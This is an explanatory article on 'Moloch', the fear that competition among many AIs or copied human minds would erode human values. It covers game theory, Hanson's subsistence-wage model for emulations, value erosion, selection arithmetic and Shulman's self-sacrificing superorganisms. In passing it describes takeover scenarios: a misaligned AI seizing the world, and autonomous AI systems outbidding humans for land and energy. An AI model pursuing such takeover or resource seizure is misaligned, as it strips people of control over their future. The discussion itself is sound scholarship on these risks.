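# Malthusian competition and "Moloch": the fear that rivalry among many AIs would erode human values

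## What is the worry about competition among many AIs?

Some people have long feared that competition among many advanced AI systems, some working for rival companies or states and others acting for themselves, would slowly erode things people care about, such as leisure, privacy, care for the weak and perhaps even conscious experience. They argue that a competitor who gave these up would gain an edge over one who kept them. The usual nickname for this process is "Moloch", after a god to whom people in the Hebrew Bible sacrifice children. The blogger Scott Alexander popularized the name in a 2014 essay, but the argument is older, and most of its parts come from game theory, population economics and the theory of evolution.

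### One power or several

A *multipolar* world has several powers with advanced AI, as it would if the United States and China each ran systems of similar strength. A *unipolar* world has one dominant power, such as a company whose AI is so far ahead that it can stop anyone else from building a rival.

In *What is a Singleton?*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom (2005) defines a *singleton* as a world order with a single decision-making agency at the top, which can prevent any threat to its own supremacy and control the main features of its domain, such as taxes and the division of territory. A democratic world republic, a world dictatorship, or a sufficiently powerful machine would be a singleton. So would a moral code that everyone followed and enforced on everyone else, even without a government. A world government would not be a singleton if independent space colonies lay within reach of Earth.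 For Bostrom, all singletons share the ability to solve global coordination problems, in which everyone would gain by acting together but each party makes things worse by acting alone.

### The prisoner's dilemma

The standard model of a coordination problem, the prisoner's dilemma, dates from early 1950, when Merrill Flood and Melvin Dresher of the RAND Corporation, an American research institute, persuaded two colleagues to play the game a hundred times in a row. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Prisoner's Dilemma*, the story about prisoners came from Albert Tucker, a mathematician who wanted to explain the game to an audience of psychologists.

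In the story, the police hold two suspects, A and B, in separate cells. Each can cooperate with the other by staying silent or defect by testifying. The payoffs are years in prison, written as negative numbers so that higher is better.

| | B cooperates | B defects |
|---|---|---|
| **A cooperates** | A: −1, B: −1 | A: −3, B: 0 |
| **A defects** | A: 0, B: −3 | A: −2, B: −2 |

If B cooperates, A gets −1 by cooperating and 0 by defecting. If B defects, A gets −3 by cooperating and −2 by defecting. A should therefore defect whatever B does, and the same reasoning applies to B. Both defect and get −2 each, although they could have had −1 each by cooperating. Telling them this would not help, because each would still gain by defecting if the other cooperated.

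This result depends on the two players meeting only once and being unable to make binding promises. Flood and Dresher's colleagues often cooperated over their hundred rounds, and game theorists later showed that rational players who expect to keep meeting indefinitely can sustain cooperation, because a player who defects can expect to be punished later. The dilemma therefore shows that rivals end up badly under specific conditions, when nobody can enforce a promise or retaliate later.

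A *multipolar trap* has the same structure, often with many more players. Each competitor gains by sacrificing something they all value, and they all end up without it. Arms races are the familiar example. In *Video and transcript of talk on can goodness compete*, the philosopher Joe Carlsmith (2025) describes two sides that each build a huge arsenal because the other is building one, when both would rather keep small arsenals and spend the savings on something else.

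### Selection and the Malthusian condition

Suspects A and B remain the only players throughout the game, but over longer periods competition can also change who the players are. In *selection*, variants that spread or survive better become a larger share of the whole, as when a drug kills most of the bacteria in a patient and the few resistant ones multiply.

Human societies may have gone through something similar. Guive Assadi's *Will Humanity Choose Its Future?* uses the rise of farming as its main historical case. Farming produced more food from a given area than hunting and gathering did, so farming societies could support more people, and they tended to win when growing populations brought the two into conflict over land. Over thousands of years, hunter-gatherers moved away, died or took up farming. Yet early farmers were more malnourished than foragers and had more disease. The geographer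 Jared Diamond called the change "the worst mistake in the history of the human race", but Assadi replies that it was not really a mistake, since no one had chosen it. Assadi offers this history as a plausible reading of the evidence, and his argument needs little more than that. He calls a repeat of the pattern an "evolutionary future", in which competition takes the world in a direction that almost nobody would have picked.

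Allan Dafoe, a political scientist and the founding director of the Centre for the Governance of AI, told the careers-advice organisation 80,000 Hours in an interview that once one group takes up an advantage, competitive pressure either forces the others to adopt it or takes away their resources. When farming spread, for example, some foragers switched to it and others died out. It is hard to tell from the result alone whether the losers changed their ways or disappeared.

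The strength of this pressure depends on how much income people have beyond what they need to survive. A *Malthusian condition*, named after the economist Thomas Malthus, is a state in which population grows until typical income only just covers the cost of staying in existence. If farmers in a valley learn to grow twice as much grain and the valley's population then doubles, each person eats no better than before. People at the margin of survival mostly cannot spend on music or the care of the old without endangering themselves. Incomes today are far above subsistence in most of the world, but Assadi notes that this may not last. If there is any limit to the wealth that a fixed stock of resources can yield, growth in income per person must stop at some point, and population could then catch up. Digital minds would let population catch up much faster, because copying a program takes far less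 time than raising a child. The economist Robin Hanson has worked out in detail how an economy of such copied minds would function.

### The argument in its general form

Winning a competition takes power, broadly including money, weapons, numbers and anything else that helps a competitor win. Because power is different from goodness, competitors can sometimes gain power by giving up something good, and those who do are more likely to win than those who refuse. If winning also brings the means to win again, the effect compounds, and in the long run whoever gave up the most good things ends up controlling the world.

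Carlsmith puts it roughly this way, and he warns that it is very abstract. By goodness he means things like consciousness, pleasure, beauty, leisure, concern for the weak and the prevention of suffering. His example is a demanding job that gives employees just enough holiday to keep them working, or none. Harsh enough competition might eliminate consciousness in the same way, like a perk, if workers without it turn out to be cheaper.

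He lists some marks of competition without defining it. There is a search through possible strategies, by deliberate planning or random variation. Something is scarce, there are agents on both sides, and more than luck decides the outcome. Success in one round also adds to a competitor's power in the next. Much of the argument depends on this last mark, because if every round began on equal terms, a competitor slightly disadvantaged by its decency would lose a little each time but would never be driven out.

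The most doubtful step in the argument is the inference that because power and goodness are different, they will diverge. Two different properties can still go together. Assadi grants that much of what is good in the present world came out of evolution and rivalry, and Carlsmith thinks it is an open question how closely consciousness, for example, is tied to being an intelligent agent. But both think it would be odd to assume that power and goodness match perfectly. If the best possible future is enormously better than a decent one, even a moderate mismatch could mean losing a great deal of value.

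*Value erosion* is the lasting loss of things people care about because keeping them is a competitive disadvantage. Dafoe coined the term, and in a handbook chapter on AI governance he generalises it from safety (Dafoe 2022). People who study AI races already worry that developers will cut corners on safety to get ahead, and the same reasoning applies to anything else that trades off against performance in a high-stakes contest. His present-day examples are privacy, relative equality and properly competitive markets. Mark Zuckerberg's prepared notes for testimony to Congress included the argument that breaking up Facebook would "strengthen Chinese companies". On that argument, open competition at home is one of the things a country gives up to compete abroad. But a company threatened with a break-up has reason to claim competitive pressure whether or not it exists, so the notes don't prove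 that it does.

Over the past two centuries, states and firms competed fiercely, yet people became richer, freer and longer-lived, which seems to count against this worry. Dafoe replies that the earlier farming revolution brought no obvious improvement of this kind, and that the industrial revolution may have helped people for a reason that need not last. Machines made human labour more productive, educated and free workers became especially valuable, and governments that wanted wealth and power needed their citizens' support. AI could change this if it replaces more labour than it assists and if rulers come to need their citizens less. Assadi adds that technology has recently changed too fast for selection to settle on the institutions best suited to any one stage, which it would have time to do if technical change slowed. These replies make it risky to project the good trend forward without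 asking what caused it, though neither shows that it will reverse.

### Two neighbouring fears

Value erosion could happen without malice, war or a rebellion by AI systems, which separates it from two better-known fears. The first is that a single *misaligned* AI, one whose goals differ from those its makers intended, takes over the world. Getting that system's goals right would solve the problem. But value erosion could happen even if every AI did exactly what its owner wanted, because owners who wanted to stay in business would have to order the same cuts as their rivals. Carlsmith supposes that engineers can give an AI any goal without difficulty. Even then, an AI with a firm rule against lying and stealing might lose to one without it. The second fear is that AI systems, or the states that rely on them, fail to reach an agreement that all of them would have preferred and end up fighting.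 The harm in such a *bargaining failure* comes from the failed negotiation, whereas value erosion can continue while everyone keeps the peace and honours every contract.

These fears can support opposite conclusions about how many powers there should be. The philosophers Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein tentatively argue that a multipolar world would be safer. Suppose each new *superintelligence*, an AI far more capable than any human, has a one in ten chance of sharing humanity's values. If only one survives to shape the future, there is a 10 percent chance that it will be friendly. If many survive, about a tenth of them will almost certainly be friendly, and people might keep some influence as junior members of a coalition, as small states do now. Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein weigh this against the danger that people become civilian casualties of long wars between AI systems.

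Selection gives a further reason for doubt, even without wars, because the friendly tenth may not stay a tenth. As an illustration, if looking after human beings slowed the friendly systems' growth slightly, so that the unfriendly ones grew 1 percent a year faster, the friendly share would fall from 10 percent to about 4 percent after a century and to less than 0.1 percent after five centuries.

A shrinking share of a growing economy can still be a growing amount, and a small group that can defend what it has may not care how large its neighbours become. Assadi gives the example of hunter-gatherers on remote islands such as the Andamans in the Indian Ocean, who kept their way of life as long as farmers had no ships that could reach them. The worry is strongest where no such refuge exists and no authority or agreement can restrain the competitors.

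### Chronology

The main works appeared over about thirty years:

- 1994: Robin Hanson, *If Uploads Come First*
- 2004: Nick Bostrom, *The Future of Human Evolution*
- 2014: Scott Alexander, *Meditations on Moloch*; Nick Bostrom, *Superintelligence*
- 2021: Andrew Critch, *What Multipolar Failure Looks Like*
- 2023: Dan Hendrycks, *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans*
- 2025: Jan Kulveit and colleagues, *Gradual Disempowerment*; Joe Carlsmith's talk on whether goodness can compete

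## Why would wages fall to subsistence in an economy of copied minds?

An *emulation*, or *em*, is a working copy of a particular human brain run on a computer. To make one, engineers would scan a brain in fine detail, model how each kind of cell responds to its inputs, and run the whole model as software. They would not need to understand how the brain thinks, much as a programmer can move a program to a new kind of computer without knowing how the program works. An em of a good lawyer could practise law, and anyone with enough hardware could run a second copy. In *If Uploads Come First*, Hanson (1994) worked out how this would affect wages. He called the copies "uploads" in that paper and "ems" in his book *The Age of Em* (2016).

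Hanson imagines an em who works as a contract lawyer and doesn't care whether more people like her exist. When someone offers to pay for a copy of her, she agrees if she expects the copy to find its life worth living, which depends on whether a lawyer's wages cover some minimum standard of living. If wages are well above that minimum, the copy needs no starting money, because it can borrow the price of its hardware and repay the loan from its earnings. She therefore keeps agreeing to new copies, and each one slightly lowers the price of legal work. She stops when wages fall to the lowest income at which she thinks a copy's life would be worth living.

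Most ems might refuse to copy themselves on these terms. Hanson's argument requires only that a few accept, as long as they are too numerous to collude to keep wages up. Their copies would take most of the work, and many of the original lawyers would lose their jobs even though the world had more lawyers than ever. Professions in which no em had trained would have little protection, since an investor could lend a copy the money to train. Hanson does expect some things to slow the change. A large group of near-identical minds may be short of new ideas, and early ems would lack good bodies, so janitors would keep their jobs longer than programmers.

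Hanson pointed out that if economic growth kept accelerating, it would soon outpace the fastest rate at which humans can have babies, so their income per person would have to rise. But the em population could grow as fast as factories could build computers.

### What a copy would earn

In io9's *What will life be like when digital brains outnumber humans?*, an interview he gave while writing the book, Hanson divides an em's wage into three parts:

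wage = hardware cost + (training cost ÷ number of trained copies) + whatever extra it takes to get two good ems to compete for the job

Suppose that hardware costs $1,000 a year to rent and run, and that training a first-rate accountant costs $1 million. If 100,000 copies share the training cost, each has to earn back only $10, so a copy could work for about $1,010 in its first year, plus the third part, which may be small. A human accountant in a rich country could not pay for food and rent with that, however good she was. Skill becomes cheap because so many workers share the cost of training. With only ten copies, each would have to earn back $100,000.

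In passages of *The Age of Em* that the economist Bryan Caplan quotes in a review for Econlib, Hanson also argues that employers would stop paying extra for workers who are unusually clever or healthy, because the best em can be as plentiful as any other. Wages would differ mainly by training cost. Firms that now hire few lawyers because lawyers are expensive would hire more of them relative to janitors. Hanson calls the outcome Malthusian. Caplan finds much of the book overconfident, but he agrees that Malthus's model, which has failed for centuries to describe human beings, would describe minds that can be copied.

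### Machines that help workers, then replace them

Wages have mostly risen since the early nineteenth century, despite repeated predictions that machines would ruin them. In *Economic Growth Given Machine Intelligence*, Hanson tries to explain both this rise and a future fall with one model. A computer that does a firm's accounts makes its sales staff more valuable, because each job is worth more when the other jobs are done well, but a computer that can also sell replaces them. Horses went through both stages, first pulling carriages and then losing their work to cars.

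In the simplest version of the model, output *Y* depends on general technology *A*, labour *L*, ordinary computers *M* and all other capital *K*:

*Y* = *A* · *L*^α · *K*^β · *M*^γ

Labour is the sum of human workers *H* and machines *U* that can do anything a human worker can. At first such machines cost too much for anyone to build, so *U* is zero. The wage is then α*Y*/*H*, so it rises with output per person. Once computers are cheap enough, investors build machine workers until one more would earn no more than the same money spent on an ordinary computer. From then on the wage follows the price of computers. If interest rates stay constant and that price halves every two years, the wage also halves every two years.

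Using numbers he considers conservative, Hanson assumes that general technology improves by 1 percent a year, the human population grows by 1.5 percent a year, and computer prices halve every two years. Under these assumptions, output grows by 4.3 percent a year before machine workers arrive and by 45 percent a year afterwards, doubling every 18 months. The number of workers, nearly all of them machines, doubles about every ten months, so output per worker falls.

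A fuller version of the model has many types of job, with people better at some than at others, so wages can rise for a long time before they drop. Under one set of assumptions, machines go from doing a quarter of job types to three quarters in four years. Hanson leaves out the creation of new kinds of jobs, but he considers that rich people may pay to be served by real humans, perhaps as a mark of status. In that case, human wages can keep rising with the economy.

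Some of his background forecasts have held up poorly. He cited a projection of past growth that gave a median date of around 2025 for the world economy to start doubling every year or two. This has not happened. He also expected emulations to come before AI, and told io9 that at the pace of the previous twenty years, machines would need two to four centuries to match people in most areas. By 2026, AI companies were selling agents that could do many office tasks, and nobody had emulated a human brain.

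This mistake doesn't undermine the wage argument, which needs only a worker that can be copied. *Economic impact of AI*, a collection of studies from the research institute Epoch AI, estimates that the memory chips shipped through 2027 could simultaneously run between 33 and 171 million agents based on leading models. The institute also found that the price of a given level of AI performance had fallen about thirteenfold a year since 2023, far faster than the halving every two years that Hanson assumed for hardware. But Hanson's second phase requires machines that can replace people in nearly all jobs, including physical ones, and a cheap agent that does part of a job may still raise the pay of the person who does the rest.

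### Who gets richer

Suppose a thousand lawyers earn $100,000 each, or $100 million in all. If a million copies replace them at $1,010 each, total pay rises tenfold to about $1 billion, although each worker earns 99 percent less. Clients get a thousand times as many lawyers, and the people who own the hardware, or who lent the copies money to get started, collect much of the new income. Hanson argued in 1994 that someone with a broad mix of investments, including shares in firms that lend to copies, could stop working and still grow richer. He advised readers to diversify and look for ways to exchange part of their future wages for other assets.

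Many people have little wealth to diversify. In *Capital in the 22nd Century* (2025), Philip Trammell and Dwarkesh Patel report that about a quarter of Americans have no wealth or owe more than they own, and that 42 percent held no stocks in 2022. They measure inequality with the Gini coefficient, which runs from 0, when everyone has the same, to 1, when one person has everything. The coefficient for American incomes before redistribution is 0.42, and it would rise to about 0.75 if all income came from capital and everyone's wealth took the same form. The highest recorded for any country is 0.63, for South Africa in 2014. Trammell and Patel expect the figure in such an economy to be above 0.75, because poorer households hold much of their wealth in houses, which contribute little to making computers or robots. They think that only a global and steeply progressive tax on capital could keep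 inequality from growing extreme. Hanson's claim that almost everyone *could* gain is arithmetically sound, but it depends on either redistribution or wider ownership of capital than exists now.

### Could governments hold wages up?

In 1994, Hanson advised politicians to tax ems if they had to and give the money to those who lost out, but not to ban copying. The bioethicist James Hughes thought this was far too grudging and called the scenario a "dismal, elitist utopia" in his book *Citizen Cyborg* (2004). When Hanson and Hughes debated it on a mailing list in 2006, Hughes proposed controls on copying, minimum wages, and collective bargaining laws that would reserve at least 30 percent of an em's processing time for its own enrichment.

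Hanson replied with an example in which running an em costs $1 a year and the legal minimum wage is $100. John Smith, an em, wants to start a business that needs 10,000 workers. Hiring them legally would cost him $1 million a year. He could instead secretly run 10,000 copies of himself for $10,000, plus the cost of hiding the computers, and his copies would presumably not report him. To stop him, a government would have to inspect every computer able to run ems efficiently, or know how many workers each product ought to require. It would also have to prevent "free wage zones" abroad, which in Hanson's view would take global governance. He also told io9 that if most countries were slow and cautious, the em economy would grow in the few that were not, and those places would soon dominate the world.

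Hughes agreed that global governance was needed, but observed that employers already evade labour laws and that the usual remedy is better enforcement, which new technology might make cheap. This is a fair answer, since Hanson showed only that evasion would be tempting, not that enforcement would be impossible. Hanson guessed that regulation might raise em wages to ten times their natural level, but if that level were $1 a year, ems would still earn only $10. A strict limit on the number of copies would raise wages more, because it would directly restrict the supply of workers, but it would need the same inspections and worldwide reach.

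### Does subsistence mean misery?

Subsistence meant hunger for a medieval peasant because food was most of the cost of staying alive, but an em's main cost is hardware. Hanson told io9 that ems in virtual reality need never feel hunger, disease or physical pain, and that spectacular surroundings would cost little compared with running the brain. Old ems could retire cheaply by running more slowly.

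Other parts of Hanson's picture are harder to accept. An em that ran out of money could lose its hardware. He also predicts that most workers would be short-lived copies, because a copy that works for eight hours and then ends needs a third as much hardware per hour worked as one that also rests for sixteen. Many people would call this death, but Hanson thinks some ems would regard it as no worse than forgetting a party because they had drunk too much, and that selection would favour ems who felt that way.

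Hanson nevertheless doesn't regard the result as a catastrophe. He compares the ems to parents who would rather have children than a rich life of leisure, and says their choice to copy themselves shows they prefer many poorer copies to one richer one. In the debate with Hughes he added that creating a life worth living is good in itself, so a high-wage policy causes a moral loss if it prevents vast numbers of ems from existing. Philosophers call the claim that an enormous population with lives barely worth living could be better than a small, very happy one the *repugnant conclusion*. Hanson said it had never seemed repugnant to him. Hughes held that merely possible people have no rights, which makes a limit on copying seem much less objectionable. Economic models can't settle that disagreement. Hanson also insists that he is forecasting what would happen if nobody intervened, not recommending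 it. Caplan complains that Hanson still sidelines biological humans, the beings his readers care about most.

### The return of Malthus

Hanson's optimism about humans depends on them continuing to own capital. In *Artificial Intelligence and Its Implications for Income Distribution and Unemployment* (2017), the economists Korinek and Stiglitz consider what would happen if AI systems acted for themselves and people could not assert ownership over them. Both groups would need resources to survive and multiply. Biology nearly fixes how much food and housing it takes to produce another person, while AI systems would use energy and silicon to produce more AI systems ever more cheaply.

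At first people would gain from trade, because the AI systems would mostly want things such as silicon that people have little direct use for. As the systems multiplied, they would bid up the price of land and energy, which people do need. The human population could then shrink without anyone starving, if many people decided they could not afford to give children the space and education they wanted for them.

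The slides *Humans, Artificially Intelligent Agents, and the Return of Malthus* (Korinek, 2018) set out the underlying model and show that as machines keep improving, both the human population and the value of a human worker's output shrink towards zero, with three exceptions. People survive if they keep all the income from land and other fixed resources, so that machines earn only their own upkeep and are, in Korinek's phrase, "emancipated but broke". They also survive if the machines have no use for the resources that go into human goods, or if the machines need something only human labour can provide. Of these conditions, ownership is the easiest for a legislature to influence.

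Korinek and Stiglitz therefore suggest forbidding people to sell their land and other scarce resources to AI systems, creating a kind of human "reservation". The law would protect people there as the sea protected the Andaman islanders. People would be tempted to sell, since AI systems might earn more from the resources and so could offer more for them. Governments could instead pay everyone an income that rose with resource prices, funded by a tax on things in fixed supply. Such a tax avoids part of Hanson's objection to minimum wages, because owners cannot move land to a place without the tax. Korinek and Stiglitz acknowledge that all of this assumes superintelligent machines would respect property rights.

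### Human wages after full automation

Automation has so far tended to raise pay, even when workers' share of total income fell. In *Resolving the automation paradox*, Autor and Kausik (2026) estimated that further automation should raise wages in the United States and all eleven other industrialised countries they studied. They attribute 16 percent of American real wage growth between 1954 and 2019 to the falling labour share. This fits the first phase of Hanson's model, in which workers earn more because output grows faster than their share of it shrinks. Even then, gains and losses may be uneven. In the most extreme scenario in Anthropic's *Economic Scenarios for Transformative AI*, AI makes the American economy 32 percent larger by 2030, but wages for cognitive work are 11.5 percent lower than they would have been without it, while other wages grow faster.

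Economists have only theory about full automation, and they disagree. Restrepo (2025), in *We Won't be Missed*, reaches nearly the same wage rule as Hanson: once computers can do all the work that growth depends on, a worker earns at most what it would cost to do the same work by computer. Labour's share of income then falls towards zero. Yet Restrepo also proves that total wages would be no lower than before. If 1 percent of workers moved to a zone without AI and went back to the old methods, they would produce as much as they used to. If that were more than they earned in the AI economy, their move would raise total output, which is impossible if competitive markets already make production as efficient as it can be. So they must earn at least as much by staying. The result applies to workers as a group, but some could lose heavily when a machine took over the last task they were trained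 for.

Restrepo's proof assumes that computing power and human skill are the only scarce resources. If production also needs land, people in the zone without AI must outbid the AI economy for it. He expects this problem to be limited because AI would help expand the supply of land and energy. The note *Moravec's Paradox and Restrepo's Model* (2025) adds that if physical tasks need enough computing power, people could go on doing them for a long time and keep a lasting share of income.

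Barnett (2025), in *AGI could drive wages below subsistence level*, thinks that scarce land and energy will eventually push wages down. If someone duplicated the whole Earth, output would double and wages would stay the same. If they duplicated the workers and machines but not the land, output would rise but not double, so each worker would produce less. Better technology has more than offset this effect since the Industrial Revolution, but it cannot do so forever. Productivity growth of 1 percent a year for 30,000 years would multiply output per unit of input by about 10^129, which is far more than the number of atoms in the observable universe. Barnett guesses there is a one in three chance that wages will fall below human subsistence within 20 years, and a two in three chance within 100.

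Economists often answer such forecasts with *comparative advantage*, the principle that even someone who is worse at everything can gain by specialising and trading. Barnett accepts the principle but points out that it only guarantees people useful work, which may not pay enough to feed them. He adds that people could still live well on dividends, welfare payments or charity.

Much of the disagreement turns on returns to scale, meaning how output responds when labour and capital grow together. With decreasing returns, doubling both less than doubles output. In *The ambiguous effect of full automation on wages*, Trammell works out what would happen to wages as machines became abundant, in a simple economy with one kind of labour and one kind of capital:

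| Returns to scale | Machines replace workers imperfectly | Machines replace workers perfectly |
|---|---|---|
| **Decreasing** | Could go either way | Wages fall |
| **Constant** | Wages rise | Could go either way |
| **Increasing** | Wages rise | Wages rise |

Hanson's growth model belongs in the top right-hand cell. His machine workers are perfect substitutes for people, and his chosen exponents add up to 0.77, less than the 1 needed for constant returns. Trammell considers constant returns a reasonable approximation for now because natural resources receive only a small share of income. Even with constant returns, wages could fall if robot-only production improved so much faster than the tools people use that investors stopped paying for those tools.

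The speed of automation also matters. In *Scenarios for the Transition to AGI*, Korinek and Suh (2024) simulated full automation within five years and found that wages collapsed as the economy approached it. They also found that slowing automation could bring workers large gains, but with a growing loss of output. Trammell disputes their calculation of where wages would eventually settle, and reports that Korinek agreed there was no particular justification for the method.

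## How could competition remove what people value?

An economy at subsistence wages could still be full of people who love music, as long as listening to it doesn't use up anything they need. Low income limits what people can afford without changing what they want. But if people who care about music earn slightly less than people who don't, and so multiply slightly more slowly, competition could eventually produce a population in which few people care about it.

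### How a small cost adds up

Suppose a population of copyable minds contains two groups. The keepers spend part of their income on something they value, such as time off, and their numbers grow by 2 percent a period. The droppers have given it up and spend the money on more copies, so they grow by 3 percent. At the start there are 99 keepers for every dropper. After *n* periods the ratio of keepers to droppers is:

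ratio = 99 × (1.02 ÷ 1.03)^*n*

The ratio of keepers to droppers shrinks by about 1 percent a period. The two groups are equal after about 471 periods, and after another 471 the keepers make up only 1 percent of the population. This can happen without anyone changing their mind or attacking anyone. The number of keepers even grows about 11,000-fold over the first 471 periods. But if the total population cannot grow, as in a Malthusian condition, any increase in droppers means an equal decrease in keepers, so the number of keepers falls along with their share.

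How long this takes depends mostly on the size of the cost and on whether the keepers go on paying it:

| Version of the example | Periods until the groups are equal |
|---|---|
| Keepers grow 2%, droppers 3% | 471 |
| The same, but only one mind in a million starts as a dropper | about 1,420 |
| Keepers grow 2%, droppers 2.1% | about 4,690 |
| Keepers lose a tenth of their number once, then both grow equally fast | never |

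Even a huge initial majority gives those who keep the value little protection against repeated losses. A one-time loss hardly matters, because their share falls from 99 percent to 98.9 percent and stays there.

People have centuries to notice the trend and respond if a period is a year, but less than sixteen months if it is a day. A population growing by 3 percent a day doubles about every 23 days, and *Whole Brain Emulation and the Evolution of Superorganisms* (Shulman, 2010) mentions models in which an economy of emulations doubles every few weeks or faster.

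The example assumes that the keepers neither stop the droppers nor copy their methods. But the keepers might grow just as fast now and enjoy the proceeds later, an idea that AI researchers call the strategy-stealing assumption. The example also assumes that some droppers exist. Assadi points out that advanced AI systems need not age or die, could store their goals with error correction, and could return to an earlier version of themselves if those goals drifted. If every mind had exactly the same values, selection could not favor some values over others until someone made a mind with different ones.

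### Farming and the slack of the present

The spread of farming is a real case in which competition left people worse off, though it acted on whole ways of life rather than on minds that can be copied. Stone Age people could not prevent it, because a band that decided to keep foraging could not stop other bands from farming.

This supports the claim that competition can make lives worse for thousands of years, but it is weaker evidence that competition removes values, because early farmers lost some of their health but still wanted to be healthy. Assadi distinguishes between these two effects. Competition can sustain a practice that people continue to dislike, which could last indefinitely if technology stopped changing. It can also change what people want, which would be harder to reverse because a society that later gained the power to choose its future would choose according to the changed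 values.

Plenty of practices survive today despite being a competitive disadvantage. Many countries restrict nuclear power more heavily than fossil fuels, although nuclear power is generally safer, and Assadi thinks these countries could become more competitive by relaxing the rules. Some constitutions and religious customs have lasted for centuries without any obvious competitive benefit.

Assadi suspects that this freedom depends on today's high incomes and rapid technical change. To illustrate the effect of rapid change, he cites the saying that generals always fight the last war, which is a criticism only if the next war will be different. If warfare stayed the same for a thousand years, armies with bad habits would keep losing until few were left.

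In Forethought's podcast interview *Consciousness and Competition*, Carlsmith uses a story about fish to answer the hopeful view that competition deserves some trust because it produced human beings and everything they care about. Small fish give rise to medium fish, which eat them. A medium fish can be glad that this happened and still have good reason not to help produce big fish.

Hanson objects that people may be too quick to disown their descendants. *Superintelligence 18*, an online reading-group guide to a chapter of Bostrom's book, quotes his observation that foragers often despised the culture of farmers, and farmers that of industrial society. In the same passage, he compares people who reject the future to parents who disown a child. He thinks they should first find out what the child enjoys and takes pride in, and listen to the child's criticisms of them. This is good advice about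 descendants who have such feelings, but it would not help with descendants who had no experiences, which Bostrom thinks competition could also produce.

### Work without joy, then without anyone

In *The Future of Human Evolution* (2004), Bostrom described two ways competition could remove what people value, and he returned to them in *Superintelligence*. In the milder scenario, leisure and enjoyment no longer give a competitive advantage. People rest and play partly because tired or bored people work badly. A digital worker that needed neither rest nor play could work all the time, and it would outcompete one that took evenings off.

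Such workers would not necessarily be miserable. According to *Superintelligence 18*, Bostrom thinks employers would probably copy people who like working. Whether that happiness survived would depend on whether it helped them work. Assadi writes that competition might strengthen traits in digital minds such as joy in work and fear of underperforming. If frightened workers were slightly more productive than cheerful ones, competition would favour the frightened ones.

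Even if spectacular surroundings cost an em little, as Hanson argued, they could distract it from work. In the discussion under *Superintelligence 18*, one commenter argued that minds indifferent to comfort would then take the jobs of minds that cared about it. Another thought surroundings could be luxurious without being distracting.

In Bostrom's more extreme scenario, minds outsource their own functions one at a time. An emulated accountant, for example, might rent a program to do her arithmetic. It is better and cheaper than she is because millions of others use the same one. She then rents programs to read contracts, plan her day and judge which clients to trust. Each program helps her keep her job and makes her more like every other accountant. If none of the programs is conscious, she may end up as a collection of unconscious parts, even though no one decided to get rid of her.

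Competition could remove what people value from a whole economy, even if that economy still produced astonishing technology. Bostrom calls the result "a Disneyland with no children", because nobody would be there to benefit.

Even if consciousness evolved because it was useful, it may not be useful in a different environment. Assadi gives the example of whales and dolphins, whose ancestors lost their feet once feet no longer served a purpose. Consciousness might have been the best way to build a clever animal out of neurons and still be an inefficient way to build a clever program.

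### Minds that accept deletion

Shulman's paper is about a different loss, in which individuals stop caring about their own survival. He calls a group of related emulations a *superorganism* if its members are ready to sacrifice themselves for the group's aims, much as worker bees do for a hive.

Human productivity varies greatly with tiredness, distraction and boredom. A superorganism could save a copy of a worker when she was rested and fully focused. For each short job, it could start that copy, delete her when the job was done, and start her again on the same hardware for the next one. Shulman thinks this might multiply output severalfold on tasks that take under an hour. The superorganism could also teach thousands or millions of copies in different ways, keep the best performers and delete the rest. Improvements in training would build on one another, so he expects them to matter more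 than the gain from using only rested workers.

Most people would refuse to live like this, but as with Hanson's contract lawyer, a few willing minds would be enough to start with. Some might accept deletion because they regarded a nearly identical copy as themselves. Shulman cites a survey in which more than a third of philosophers accepted or leaned towards the view that a person survives if a machine destroys her body and builds an exact copy elsewhere. He concedes that the question was about a person's successor, not copies that exist alongside her. Others might accept deletion for a cause, like a soldier willing to die for her country.

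When wages barely cover the cost of hardware, even a modest advantage is enough to drive others out. Superorganisms could bid up the price of computing until emulations who wanted to keep living could no longer afford it. A country could ban such groups, but it would risk falling behind one that allowed them.

Shulman extends this to war. Suppose that either of two countries could destroy the other by striking first, but that retaliation would kill 90 percent of the attacker's own population. Ordinary people would dread a 90 percent chance of death. A superorganism could treat the losses as a larger version of the deaths that occur every working day, and replace its dead members using hardware it built with the spoils. A country of ordinary people would then have less reason to expect the threat of retaliation to deter a neighbouring superorganism.

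The same trait might help end the competition. Copies with identical, well-tested values could trust one another, and regular deletion would keep those values from diverging. Two rival superorganisms could send joint teams to inspect each other's territory, then restore the inspectors to an earlier saved state so that they took no secrets home. Shulman thinks such methods could produce a singleton able to restrain further competition, although they could also staff a permanent police state. The Singularity Institute, a research group concerned with the dangers of very powerful AI, published the paper. In his reply, *Shulman On Superorgs*, Hanson treats the paper as an extra argument for the institute's view that a single powerful mind would soon rule the world.

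Much of this depends on features of copied brains that nobody has been able to test, such as whether a mind stays sane when people repeatedly restart it from the same point. Shulman expects most alterations to an emulation's software to leave it impaired or mentally ill. He argues that competitors might adopt risky ones anyway, because in a Malthusian economy a group that fell behind might be unable to pay for its existence.

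### Colonists who spend everything on speed

Competition might matter even more at the edge of settled space, where governments could not easily follow colonists. Hanson (1998), in *Burning the Cosmic Commons*, asked what those colonists would eventually be like, partly to find out whether a wave of alien colonists could have passed through our region of the galaxy and left it looking as empty as it does.

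In his model, colonists launch "seeds", ships that can start a new colony, towards "oases" such as stars. Whoever arrives first owns the oasis, because a claim would be hard to enforce against ships travelling at a large fraction of the speed of light. Colonists differ in what they want and how they behave, and colonization continues for a very long time.

Suppose that each colony at the front of the wave launches a million seeds and that one in 10,000 survives to found another colony. Each colony then has a hundred successors, far more than it needs to keep its line going. Some colonists could leave sooner with fewer seeds, or fly further and lose more of them on the way. They would still have successors, and those successors would pull ahead and become the new front. Others could then overtake them by the same method. Hanson writes the number of successors per colony as:

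*G* = *R* ÷ (*C* × *A*)

Here *R* is the stock of resources that a colony builds up before launching, *C* is the cost of a seed, and *A* is the number of seeds that must set out for one to survive. The colonists who stay in front use the strategy with the highest average speed that keeps *G* at 1 or more. At that speed they have given up all their spare growth to go faster, so *G* is exactly 1 and on average only one seed from each oasis succeeds.

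Colonists would also devote enormous resources to building sturdier ships. If the danger is the same at every point of the journey, making a ship twice as hard to destroy raises a one-in-a-trillion chance of survival to one in a million, so that ship is worth as much as a million ordinary ones. A colony that held back resources for schools or gardens would have fewer or weaker ships and would fall behind the leading colonies.

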